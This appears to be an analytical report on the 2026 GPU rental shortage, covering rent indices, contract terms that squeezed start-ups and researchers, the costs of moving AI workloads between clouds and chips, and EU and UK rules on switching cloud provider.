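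Few other developers could copy either company. AIStockWire's count leaves $168 billion for all other buyers. Microsoft and Meta have $136 billion of that, so everyone else has about $32 billion, or 2% of the full count. The newsletter counts only public contracts, and small customers rarely publish theirs, so their real share is higher. Still, a supplier dividing scarce chips will give priority to a customer that offers $100 billion.

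The two developers had advantages besides money. Cloud companies wanted to sell the developers' models and invested partly to get them. Anthropic also had compiler specialists who could make its software run well on TPUs. A smaller developer without these advantages can more easily rent Nvidia GPUs from several clouds, as OpenAI did at first. That protects it from a single cloud's prices or refusals, but it has to find a cloud with chips to spare.

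## Who could rent GPUs in the shortage of 2026

Developers who wanted H100s in early 2026 had many clouds to ask, but supply was short. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. A year earlier, in March 2025, *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) had counted more than a hundred companies renting out GPUs and called it a buyers' market. Jensen Huang had just said that once Blackwell chips shipped in volume, "you couldn't even give Hoppers away", referring to the H100 and the slightly newer H200.

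### The price of a one-year contract

According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Both figures are midpoints of a range that leaves out the cheapest and most expensive quarters of the market. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the range.

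| Period | One-year contract | Composite index | On demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | Not available | Not available |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 |
| February 2026 | $1.80–2.35 | $2.83 | Sold out |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 | Sold out |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | Not available | Sold out |

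The rental price history supports the reported rise, but the ranges are wide. A buyer with a good deal in March paid about as much as a buyer with a bad deal in October. Rents in April were still lower than in early 2023, when the H100 was new.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise partly to demand from AI coding agents, image and video generators, and companies running openly released models. Memory chips also became much more expensive over the winter, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new clusters, which limited supply.

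Other sources reported smaller increases. Chinese industry sources put the rise in H100 rents since October at 20–30%, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*. Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that neoclouds' on-demand prices for several GPU models had risen 15–20% since January.

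SemiAnalysis's public figures for one-year contracts stop in April, but other data cover later months. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the computing exchange Ornn put the H100 at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that, by October, Ornn's data showed prices had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the newer H200.

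Contract prices for the newest chips, the B300 and GB300, then fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to SemiAnalysis findings reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). NOWnews, relaying The Information, quoted an executive who had seen some multi-year rents fall 30–40% within weeks. A chip whose rent had risen 120% would still rent for almost twice its January price after a 10% fall. In December, Indian start-ups were paying 20–70% more than a year earlier, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*.

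### How a rent index is built

Most GPU rental contracts are private, so anyone compiling a price index has to choose which prices to count. For its index of one-year contracts, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and brokers every month. It checks their answers against transactions, including a few it arranges itself. Because the index covers only one contract length, customers switching from short contracts to long ones doesn't by itself change it.

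SemiAnalysis's composite index is an hourly average of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and online marketplaces, and gives hyperscalers the most weight. For the H100, SemiAnalysis blends in its survey results. It rejects sudden jumps that look like errors, and when a source stops providing prices, it reuses the last one for a limited time.

The one-year price index rose 38% between October and March, while the composite index fell from $2.84 to $2.80. Advertised prices are probably the main reason for the difference. Clouds usually leave on-demand prices unchanged for months, so when demand rises, the machines fill up long before the price changes.

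Advertised and actual prices also differed in October. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed rentals at neoclouds ($2.74) with the median of 36 advertised rates ($3.53). EconoTimes cautions that the two are not directly comparable. The index gives more weight to large rentals, and large customers can usually negotiate discounts, which would explain part of the gap.

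In late 2026 S&P Global Energy began publishing daily US prices for four Nvidia GPUs. The prices cover on-demand and interruptible (spot) rental but not long contracts, which account for most of the money in the market. Most index data also come from neoclouds, although hyperscalers account for more of the demand for GPUs, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by 聯合新聞網.

### What a price leaves out

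An index of completed rentals counts only the customers who got chips. Suppose 100 customers each ask for 64 GPUs and the clouds have room for 40 of those customers. If the 40 pay $2.35 per GPU-hour, the index shows $2.35. It would show the same price if the clouds had turned away ten customers instead of 60, at least until the clouds raised their rates. In February 2026, SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out, but the composite index stood at $2.83, a normal level.

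The price also doesn't show how long customers had to wait. By spring, they had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Anyone who needed chips at once could try for spare machines, and SemiAnalysis heard of customers competing to pay AWS $14 an hour for a B200. Others rented part of a cluster from a customer who had one.

Some large neoclouds stopped renting out single servers. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to gmays's *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*, a short summary on a news aggregator.

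A longer minimum contract can matter far more than a higher hourly rate. A company that needs 500 H100s for six months would pay about $5.1 million at $2.35 per GPU-hour. If the shortest contract on offer is three years, it must commit to about $30.9 million at the same rate.

Sellers also asked for money in advance. SemiAnalysis's contract prices assume that the customer pays 25% up front. For 500 H100s over one year, that is about $2.6 million of a $10.3 million bill. By mid-2026, some neoclouds wanted full payment in advance. SemiAnalysis's *how to price a gpu loan* explains that this could cover the cost of building the cluster, so the customer was in effect financing its supplier. A company with plenty of revenue but little cash could accept the hourly price and still fail to get the chips.

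### What a lab, a start-up and a university group met

Leading AI developers mostly bought contracts of four or five years, often for 50 to 100 megawatts at a time, which SemiAnalysis equates with roughly 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s. They signed early and had a say in the cluster's design, including its network and storage. For a neocloud, one such sale replaced dozens of small ones and made it easier to borrow.

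Large customers also got better prices. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reports that in late November SpaceX cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12. The cut, of up to 35%, only brought small customers closer to the bulk rates that Anthropic and Google already had. Sen also relayed a report that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. Start-ups were struggling to find a few hundred GPUs at the time.

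Start-ups that needed several hundred GPUs normally looked for contracts of one to three years. That part of the market nearly stopped working for most of 2026, because almost all new capacity went into contracts of up to five years. Some start-ups signed for more than four years and paid over 20% in advance, which had been unusual for contracts that long. Indian start-ups were also pushed towards three-year terms.

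By December, some AI start-ups had rented more GPUs than they needed and were quietly trying to rent out the surplus, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. The shortage itself probably caused part of this surplus, because start-ups that could only get long contracts had to guess their needs years ahead.

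A university group usually needs fewer chips for less time, and its grant has a fixed budget and an end date. Renting 64 H100s for two months at October's median advertised rate of $3.53 per GPU-hour would cost about $330,000. A one-year contract at $2.35 per GPU-hour would cost $1.3 million, and the chips would sit idle for ten months unless the group could share them. On-demand rental therefore suits the group best, but on-demand H100s were the first to sell out.

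### Why so many clouds ran out at once

A hundred clouds were selling GPUs, but they were all selling to the same few very large buyers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab could even fill a neocloud indirectly, by renting its chips through a hyperscaler. Most neoclouds also preferred five-year contracts, so little was left for anyone else. One contract for 48,000 GPUs uses as many chips as 96 start-ups wanting 500 each.

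Older chips also stayed off the market because the labs renewed their H100 contracts, in some cases at the rate they had agreed two or three years before and for as long as four more years. Analysts had expected the labs to give up those chips as Blackwell clusters opened.

Suppose 20 clouds each own 6,000 H100s, rented on three-year contracts, a third of which end each year. If every tenant left when their contract ended, 40,000 GPUs would come free each year. If tenants renewed their contracts on 80% of these GPUs, only 8,000 would come free, an average of 400 per cloud. A start-up that needs 500 linked GPUs might then find no single cloud with enough.

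Nvidia's allocation of new chips mostly changed where customers had to wait. Trainium was not an easy alternative, because large customers had already reserved most of it.

### Public computing for researchers

US researchers can also apply for free computing through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and non-profit organisations. Successful applicants get time on public supercomputers or credits to spend with commercial providers. Microsoft pledged $20 million in Azure credits, and Nvidia pledged $30 million, including $24 million of time on its own cloud service.

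By September 2025 the NSF said the pilot had connected more than 400 research teams with computing and other resources. The figure doesn't show how many teams the pilot turned away.

CloudBank lets researchers open accounts with AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and IBM, and handles billing and training. The University of California's San Diego and Berkeley campuses and the University of Washington run it, and the NSF has funded it since 2019, starting with a $5 million grant. CloudBank owns no chips, and although a group with accounts at all four clouds can check each one for available GPUs, its credits don't give it priority over a customer with a five-year contract.

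The Microsoft and Nvidia cloud pledges total $44 million. At $2.35 an hour, that would rent about 2,100 H100s for a year, or five for each of 400 teams. At the rate of Anthropic's $9.9 billion computing bill for the third quarter of 2026, it would last about ten hours. This comparison understates the pilot's resources because the pilot also gives out time on public machines, and Anthropic's bill includes the cost of serving its customers. Even so, the pledges are enough for small experiments and teaching but far too small for training a model like those of the leading developers.

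### Whether more sellers kept prices down

Defenders of a market with many clouds can reply that rents would have been even higher with only a few. The best evidence is from 2025, when TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reported that smaller providers had pushed down the average rent for an older Nvidia chip from about $3.20 an hour early in the year to $2.80 some months later. AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle left their rates largely unchanged. Customers willing to use a less familiar company could therefore pay less, an option they would not have had if only the big clouds had rented out the chip.

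But rents were also falling for other reasons. Patel and colleagues attributed the decline through 2024 to rising H100 production and to buyers turning their attention to Blackwell. Both would have lowered prices even with fewer sellers. In 2026 rents rose even though there were still many sellers.

The venture investor Tunguz found in April 2026 that the price gap between the cheapest and most expensive B200 providers had widened sharply since September. Competition should narrow that gap, but a low price draws customers from other sellers only if the cheap provider has chips to rent. Some buyers even paid more than the current on-demand rate for a long contract to secure supply, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

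Once every chip is rented, the price depends mainly on how much customers will pay for a fixed number of chips. A few dominant sellers could raise the price by holding chips back or building more slowly, though this is harder when they have many rivals. Competition probably has little effect on the price in a severe shortage, but it should matter more as supply loosens and sellers have to look for customers.

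The November price fall fits that account. SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply for one- to three-year contracts. Nvidia's programme for neoclouds is bringing more than 600 megawatts online, enough for roughly 290,000 GB300s at the conversion above, and SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts. By November, buyers could reserve up to 20,000 GB300s for February 2027 and negotiate the price.

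These companies are adding chips as well as competition, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from having more sellers. Weaker demand may have contributed too. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that growth in business spending on AI has slowed sharply as the price of using models has dropped, which would eventually limit what AI companies can pay for GPUs.

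Elon Musk responded to the November figures by saying that there are now two markets. He said rents for large clusters with fast links were still rising steeply, and had fallen mainly for clusters of under 5,000 GPUs without demanding network needs. SpaceX rents out large clusters, so he has an interest in saying so. But few companies can run large clusters. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues considered CoreWeave the only company outside the hyperscalers with experience reliably running 10,000 or more H100s together. If Musk is right, the new sellers are making GPUs cheaper for start-ups and university groups first, and a developer that needs tens of thousands of linked chips still has only a handful of companies to rent from.

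## Moving an AI workload between clouds and between chips

A customer whose cloud is full or too expensive can move more easily if other clouds offer the same chip. A model that runs on H100s at AWS should run on H100s at Google Cloud with little change to the model's code. Most of the work of moving involves things other than the chip, such as the network, the stored data and the contract.

### The same GPU in three clouds

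*Usability Evaluation of Cloud for HPC Applications* (Sochat, Milroy and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran the same 11 programs on AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and the laboratory's own machines. The programs were physics simulations and benchmarks, but like AI training they need many linked processors. The team wanted 256 GPUs of the newest type that all three clouds could provide. It could not get that many of a recent generation from any of them, so it used the V100, which was three generations old.

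Even the V100 varied between clouds. Google's version had half the memory of AWS's and Azure's. An eight-GPU machine cost $34.33 an hour at AWS and $22.03 at Azure. Some of Azure's GPUs had error correction switched off, while the other clouds kept it on. Error correction protects results but can slow a GPU by up to 15%.

The network caused much of the extra work. Each cloud links its machines differently, so the team built separate containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). AWS and Azure each needed their own communication software, while Google Cloud needed nothing special. The team also had to write its own installer for the network drivers on Azure's version of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. It built 220 containers in all and used 74.

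GPU access was also uneven. AWS never granted the small reservation the team requested in early August for testing, and instead offered a 48-hour block in the last week of the month. The team gave up on one of AWS's two GPU set-ups because it required new cluster software to run with old drivers. One of the 11 programs never ran on cloud GPUs because two pieces of software it relied on needed different versions of CUDA.

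These were tests, and a company with a live product has more to move. Each cloud has its own system for recording which employees and programs can read which files, so engineers must rewrite and check those rules. Storage is easier to move because the big clouds' storage services work in similar ways. The customer may also start with a GPU quota of zero on the new cloud, and must still pay the old one for any capacity it reserved.

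### How SkyPilot picks a cloud

SkyPilot, open-source software from the University of California, Berkeley, automates part of this work. It builds on Sky Computing. As *The Sky Above The Clouds* (2022) defines it, customers send their jobs to a broker, which selects the clouds and manages the work there. *SkyPilot* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) described a version for AWS, Azure and Google Cloud that handled batch jobs (those that run to completion without a user waiting), such as training a model or labelling a set of photographs.

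The user describes a job as a series of tasks. For each task, the user lists the acceptable chips, the size of the data and, if possible, how long the task would take on each chip. SkyPilot then searches a catalogue of more than 76,000 offers for every combination of cloud, location and machine that would work. A request for a single V100 had 79 matches worldwide. From these, the optimiser picks the combination with the lowest total:

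*Total cost = compute cost (hours × hourly price, summed over tasks) + transfer cost (gigabytes × price per gigabyte, summed over every move of data between tasks)*

SkyPilot can't simply choose the cheapest machine for each task, because moving data from the first task's cloud to one with a cheaper chip for the second may be expensive. One job with two tasks had 2,170 possible plans, and SkyPilot found the best in about a second using integer linear programming, a standard method for problems made up of yes-or-no choices. Users can also ask it to minimise time.

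If the chosen location has no machines free, SkyPilot rules it out for a while, recalculates and tries the next location. Finding eight V100s on AWS took three to five attempts.

One SkyPilot test trained an image-recognition model on 150 GB of pictures stored at AWS. Training on a V100 at AWS cost $85. Sending the pictures to Google Cloud cost $13 and training there on a TPU cost $44, a total of $57, so SkyPilot moved the data. The $41 saved on compute would cover moving roughly 450 GB, and SkyPilot left the data at AWS when the dataset was four times as large, at 600 GB.

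The largest saving came from a language-model job whose first step needed a secure processor that only Azure offered. Running the whole job on Azure took 15.4 hours and cost $165. SkyPilot spread it over three clouds and finished in 5.8 hours for $33, a saving of 80%.

Almost all of that saving came from training on a TPU instead of four V100s, which cut the training cost from $163 to $32. SkyPilot can choose between a GPU and a TPU only if the user supplies a program that runs on both. The models were also small, and SkyPilot's developers chose the tests. A large language model written only for GPUs would benefit much less.

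### How often the chips are there

Later research has measured where GPUs are available, mostly by requesting spot machines. In *SkyNomad*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked 13 Google Cloud zones every ten minutes for two weeks, requesting 16 H100s in each. Some zones nearly always had them, others almost never did, and one had them at night but not during the day.

The zones rarely lost their spare chips at the same time, so a customer who could use six regions could almost always find some. The most dependable zone, in India, had chips 95% of the time, but its price was four times the lowest. In a simulation based on these records, a 100-hour job cost $2,800 to $3,000 when limited to one region and about $700 when it could use any of eight.

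SkyNomad, which extends SkyPilot, moves a job between regions as prices and availability change. In trials on AWS with older and smaller GPUs, it cost 10–55% less than staying in the best single region, even after transfer fees of up to 16% of the total. Each job used one machine, and each trial stayed within one company's cloud. The results are therefore better evidence for using many regions, which a single hyperscaler can offer, than for using rival clouds.

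Spot capacity is scarcer for large models. *ShuntServe* (Jeong, Song and colleagues, 2026) monitored AWS's Oregon region for six days in March 2026. There were enough spot H100s to run Llama 3 405B, a large open model, only 28.64% of the time, and B200s were never available. *ShuntServe* instead combined three cheaper types of Nvidia GPU to run smaller models, and improved cost efficiency by about 32% over on-demand machines.

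Spreading a job over several spot machines at one site gives little protection against interruption. In *Ding-Dong Ditch*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) sent 336,033 spot requests to AWS and Azure for many types of machine. When a cloud took back one machine, it usually took back another of the same type at the same site within three minutes.

None of these three studies measured reserved capacity or tried to get a large cluster. A broker can only choose from what the clouds have free, and when Sochat and colleagues tried to get 256 newer GPUs, they could not find them at any of three clouds.

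### A petabyte of data and a thousand GPUs

Clouds typically charge little or nothing for data coming in and much more for data going out. *HELIOS* (2026) lists July 2026 egress prices of $0.09 per gigabyte at AWS, $0.087 at Azure and $0.12 at Google Cloud. Large transfers usually get a lower rate. At $0.05 per gigabyte, for example, moving one petabyte (a million gigabytes) would cost $50,000.

Renting 1,000 H100s at $2.35 an hour, the one-year contract price in March 2026, costs about $1.69 million for a 30-day month. The egress fee is 3% of that, or 7 cents per GPU-hour, so moving to a rival that charges 10 cents less per GPU-hour would recover the fee within the month. Even at Google's list price, the fee would be $120,000, or 7% of a month's rent.

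The fee matters much more to a customer with a lot of data and little computing. A research group that rents 64 H100s for a week pays about $25,000, so moving a petabyte to those chips would cost twice as much as renting them. Sending a petabyte between clouds every week would add about 13% to the rent for the 1,000-GPU job. Finished models are cheap to move, since even a terabyte costs about $90 at AWS's list price.

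Few customers have a petabyte to move. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which most datasets used for machine learning in Microsoft's products were between 1 GB and 1 TB. EU rules also limit what providers can charge customers for switching.

A large customer can lose more money on idle GPUs during a transfer than it pays in transfer fees. At the speed Yang and colleagues estimated, about 20 minutes per terabyte, moving a petabyte would take two weeks. If the 1,000 GPUs sat idle throughout, the wasted rent would be about $790,000, nearly 16 times the fee. The customer can avoid most of this by copying the data before the rental starts or by running several transfers at once.

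### Private links between AWS and Google Cloud

AWS and Google Cloud now sell direct connections between their networks. *AWS and Google Launch Mutual Connectivity Service* (Jander, 2025) described the announcement as a sign that both companies take customers who use several clouds more seriously. AWS made its side generally available on 13 April (AWS, 2026), and Google's matching service left preview at about the same time (Okuri, 2026, *AWS Interconnect*). InfoQ (2026) reported that the link was available between five pairs of regions.

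AWS charges by the hour for the speed the customer chooses, with no fee per gigabyte. A link of 10 gigabits per second between the two companies' sites in Northern Virginia costs $12.33 an hour, or about $9,000 a month. At full speed, it would carry a petabyte in a little over nine days, for about $2,700 on AWS's side instead of $50,000. Google may add its own charges. The price also rises with distance. A customer that connects its machines in Singapore through the same link pays $51.78 an hour.

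Since May, customers have also been able to use one free 500-megabit-per-second link in each region. It can carry about 160 terabytes a month, so moving a petabyte would take about six months. AWS (2026) said in May that Oracle's connection was in public preview and that Azure would follow later in the year.

The links make it cheaper to keep copies of data in two clouds, or to run an application in one cloud and its AI model in another. They are far too slow to split a training run between them. Each H100 in a training cluster typically has a network connection of 400 gigabits per second, 40 times the capacity of the whole 10-gigabit link.

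In 2023, Yang and colleagues hoped that clouds would let customers move data between them for free, but expected the dominant clouds to resist. AWS has gone further toward free transfer than their forecast implied, though customers who send data over the ordinary internet still pay by the gigabyte.

### Why code written for CUDA stays behind

Changing chips creates a different problem. CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in 2007, is a system for programming its GPUs that includes compilers and large libraries of ready-made routines. Most AI engineers never write CUDA code. They write in PyTorch, which passes each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, to a small program on the chip called a kernel. Nvidia and others have spent years tuning these kernels.

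A TPU can't run a CUDA kernel because it uses a different set of instructions. A line-by-line translation may give correct answers but would usually run slowly. Engineers tune a GPU kernel around thousands of small tasks running at once and the exact amount of fast memory on the chip. A TPU passes numbers through a large grid of multipliers, in an order that a compiler mostly works out in advance. Engineers therefore often have to redesign the kernel, using Google's Pallas for a TPU or Amazon's Neuron Kernel Interface for Trainium.

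A model built only from common PyTorch operations is much easier to move if the new chip has a backend, which supplies a kernel for each operation. Google and Amazon are both replacing their older backends with ones that behave more like PyTorch on a GPU.

An abstract for the PyTorch Conference (2026) acknowledges that TPUs have long been associated with Google's own frameworks, TensorFlow and JAX. In April, *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) announced a new PyTorch backend for TPUs. The backend runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, as PyTorch users expect, which makes faults easier to trace. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, it was still in private testing in early September, with an open release expected in October. Kernels remain specific to the TPU even with the new backend.

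Amazon's equivalent is TorchNeuron. According to AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?*, a model written in standard PyTorch runs on Trainium2 or Trainium3 once the engineer sets the device to "neuron". The software is in public beta. AWS promises that the model will run, but engineers who need more speed still have to write kernels.

When a chip's PyTorch backend is replaced, customers who have already ported their models also have to adapt their code again to stay current. AWS notes that TorchNeuron is the third PyTorch system for its AI chips since 2019. AWS (2025) announced in December that PyTorch 2.9 is the last version that works with TorchNeuron's predecessor on Trainium. PyTorch says TorchTPU will replace PyTorch/XLA, the existing backend for Google's TPUs.

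Inference has become easier to move than training, because many companies run models through the same free programs. vLLM, one of the most popular, can run PyTorch models on TPUs without changes to the model's code. SGLang supports TPUs through a separate JAX version, and LMSYS (2026) reported in July that a native PyTorch version would follow later in the year. Companies that serve well-known open models can leave most of the porting to the programs' maintainers, but a company with an unusual model design may have to write the missing kernels itself.

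AI coding tools should make moving between chips cheaper. They are well suited to rewriting kernels, because a program can check each attempt against the old kernel's output and measure its speed. They help less with faults that appear only across thousands of chips, or with tiny rounding differences that build up over weeks of training. Engineers still need time on the new chips to find those problems, and the chips are scarce.

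### What ports have cost

There is little public evidence on how much time and effort porting takes, and most of it comes from customers chosen by the chip sellers. Splash Music, which turns humming into songs, cut its costs by 54% after moving from GPUs to Trainium, according to a machine-written summary of an AWS talk on DEV Community. The summary doesn't include how long the move took. Reactor's port of one model to Trainium took a few months, and Anthropic says its software for several chip families took years.

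Published cases probably make porting look easier than it is, because teams that abandon a port have little reason to announce it and chip sellers have even less. The Livermore team is unusual in listing its failures, which occurred even though it stayed on Nvidia chips.

Whether a port pays for itself depends on how many chips the customer rents. Suppose the port takes four engineers three months, at $400,000 a year each, and the new chip does the same work for 30% less. The port then costs $400,000. A customer spending $1.69 million a month on 1,000 H100s would save about $507,000 a month and recover the cost in under four weeks. A customer with 50 H100s would save about $25,000 a month and need 16 months, by which time it might want to move to a newer chip.

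### Leaving the cloud and leaving the chip

Customers can move to another cloud that rents the same GPU, or stay with their cloud and move to a different chip, such as from GPUs to Trainium at AWS. The table compares these two moves.

| | Same GPU, another cloud | Different chip, same cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch code | Carries over | Mostly carries over, with testing |
| Custom kernels | Carry over | Need rewriting |
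| Network and cluster software | Needs rebuilding | Needs partial rebuilding |
| Stored data | Customer pays to move it | Stays in place |
| Access rules | Need rewriting | Stay in place |
| Spending commitment | Customer still owes it | May count towards it |

Customers can move between clouds that offer Nvidia chips without rewriting their software, but this may deepen their dependence on Nvidia. A company that can take its CUDA code to a cheaper cloud has less reason to spend months preparing a version for TPUs.

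An AWS customer that moves from GPUs to Trainium has the opposite problem. It can leave its data where it is and may save money, but it can't run the new version of its software on any other cloud. Unless it also keeps its CUDA version up to date, it becomes less dependent on Nvidia and more dependent on Amazon. TPU customers are in the same position with Google until Crux and Oracle open their TPU services in 2027.

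Better software also can't release a customer from its contract. The 1,000-GPU customer in the example above could move its data for $50,000, but with six months left on a take-or-pay contract, it would still owe its old cloud about $10 million.

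## EU and UK rules on switching cloud provider

The EU and the UK have both tried to make it easier to switch cloud provider. The EU passed a law that binds every cloud company with EU customers, while the UK's competition authority, the CMA, has so far relied on promises from AWS and Microsoft. Both measures were designed for ordinary cloud customers, such as a retailer with a large database, and they do much less for a company that rents a block of GPUs for years.

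### Which services the EU's Data Act covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), usually called the Data Act, deals largely with data from connected products such as cars and factory machines, but its Chapter VI covers switching between "data processing services", the legal term for cloud services. The Act came into force on 11 January 2024 and began to apply on 12 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Understanding switching rights under the Data Act* (2025).

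A data processing service gives customers access over a network to a shared pool of computing resources. Customers can increase or reduce their use on demand, with little effort from the provider. The definition covers infrastructure, platforms for building applications and finished software. The rules apply wherever the provider is based, so CoreWeave has the same duties to a German customer as a German cloud would.

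A GPU rented by the hour fits this definition easily. A cluster reserved for three years fits less well, since the customer keeps the same machines and can't scale down, but it probably still counts if the provider runs the machines as part of its cloud and sells the same product to others. Leasing a whole data centre or buying a TPU system probably falls outside the Act, because the customer gets a building or equipment rather than a share of a pool. Arrangements between these cases are open to argument.

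### What a provider must do when a customer leaves

Article 23 requires providers to remove commercial, technical and contractual obstacles that stop customers from switching or using several clouds at once. The articles that follow set out more specific duties.

A contract must let the customer start a switch with no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, and must keep the service running meanwhile. If 30 days is not technically feasible, the provider must explain why and can take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the period once, and has at least 30 days after it ends to retrieve its data.

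The contract must also list the data the customer can take when it leaves. For an AI developer, this should include its training data, saved checkpoints and finished models. The provider can withhold data about its own systems that would reveal trade secrets. Moving a petabyte takes about two weeks at SkyPilot's estimated speed, so even a large AI customer could usually finish within 30 days.

Until 12 January 2027, a cloud provider can charge a customer no more for switching than the switch costs the provider. From that date, it can't charge for switching at all. It can still charge egress fees to a customer that uses two clouds side by side, but only at cost.

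Technical help is the weakest of these duties for AI chips. The old provider of raw infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help the customer reach "functional equivalence", meaning that the features both services share should give comparable results on the new cloud. It must supply documentation, support and, where appropriate, tools, but it doesn't have to develop new technology. Under Article 24, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, its technical duties cover only its own services.

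Under the EU Data Act, if a customer moved H100 workloads from AWS to Azure, AWS would have to explain how its network and cluster software works, but it wouldn't have to make the customer's programs run on Azure. A customer leaving Trainium for GPUs would still have to write its own CUDA kernels. The Act also doesn't require Google or Amazon to let other clouds offer their chips.

According to Hannes Snellman's copy of the text, Article 29 requires providers to tell customers which services are very complex or costly to leave, or impossible to leave without major changes, and to publish this information. A cloud that rents out a chip available nowhere else might therefore have to warn customers, though the warning wouldn't make leaving cheaper.

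### The exception for custom-built services

Article 31 of the EU Data Act exempts some services from the limits on switching charges and from the duty to help with functional equivalence. To qualify, a provider must have built most of the service's main features for one customer, or developed all its components for that customer, and must not offer the service at broad commercial scale in its catalogue. The rules on notice and data export still apply, and the provider must tell the customer before signing which duties do not apply.

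Amazon could plausibly claim this exception for a site like Project Rainier, which it built for Anthropic. A cloud provider would have more trouble claiming it for 1,000 GPUs in standard servers, even if the customer had chosen the storage and network layout. The exception could therefore leave the largest AI developers with the least legal protection, although they are also the customers best able to negotiate their own terms.

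### Termination penalties

The EU Data Act gives customers a right to leave a cloud provider on two months' notice, but a customer who leaves a three-year contract early may still owe a penalty. The Act bans switching charges from January 2027, but its definition of those charges excludes ordinary service fees and early termination penalties. It also leaves the consequences of ending a contract to national law, except where the Act provides otherwise.

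A customer could argue that a penalty equal to all the remaining rent is an obstacle to switching, which Article 23 forbids. The provider could reply that the Act expressly treats penalties separately from switching charges, and that it bought the GPUs because the customer committed to three years. The provider's argument seems stronger for a moderate penalty than for one that makes leaving pointless. This dispute matters far more to a company renting GPUs than the fees that the Act abolishes do.

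### How providers changed their terms

The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what Microsoft and AWS had done and promised by March 2026. In September 2025, Microsoft stopped charging EU and UK customers more than cost for standard transfers between Azure and other clouds. AWS published a register of the data formats that customers can export from its 200-plus services.

All three big clouds already waived egress fees for customers who left, provided they moved within 60 days at Google and Microsoft or 90 days at AWS. Google told the CMA that 60 days was long enough for the Data Act's various deadlines, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*.

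### What the UK investigation found

The CMA published its decision on cloud services on 31 July 2025, after a 21-month investigation. According to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. The shares below cover the UK and the European Economic Area together.

| Provider | Infrastructure, 2024 | Platforms, 2024 |
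|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| AWS | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. The CMA concluded that competition was not working well, and that Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. As an illustration, it said that UK customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% higher than in a competitive market.

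Egress fees were one reason customers stayed with their cloud provider. The fees most affected small customers and those that stored a lot of data relative to their spending. Customers also found it hard to compare and connect services from different clouds, and their staff often knew only one cloud well. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that OVHcloud, a European cloud company, told the CMA that such technical barriers were the biggest obstacle to switching.

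The CMA also objected to Microsoft's software licences. Microsoft sometimes charges AWS and Google more for products such as Windows Server and SQL Server than it charges some of its own Azure customers. AWS and Google pass on at least part of the cost, which makes their clouds more expensive for companies that depend on this software. These licences matter less to a company training a model, since most AI software runs on Linux, which is free.

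The CMA was less concerned about committed-spend agreements, which give customers a discount for promising to spend a minimum amount. It found that these agreements were widespread and influenced where customers put their work, but that rivals could still compete profitably against them. It decided that they did not harm competition in their current form.

That conclusion applies well to a retailer whose cloud use grows every year, because rival providers can compete for its new work. It applies less well to a company with a fixed block of GPUs, because its take-or-pay contract may already cover all the computing it needs.

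### Why AI chips stayed at the edge of the inquiry

The CMA concluded that renting out AI accelerators was not yet having much effect on competition in cloud infrastructure, because customers can't use them in place of ordinary computing and only a few customers, mainly AI developers, rent them. It expected AI to matter more to customers' choice of cloud over time. It also considered Microsoft, AWS and Google much stronger than other clouds in AI chips and AI services combined.

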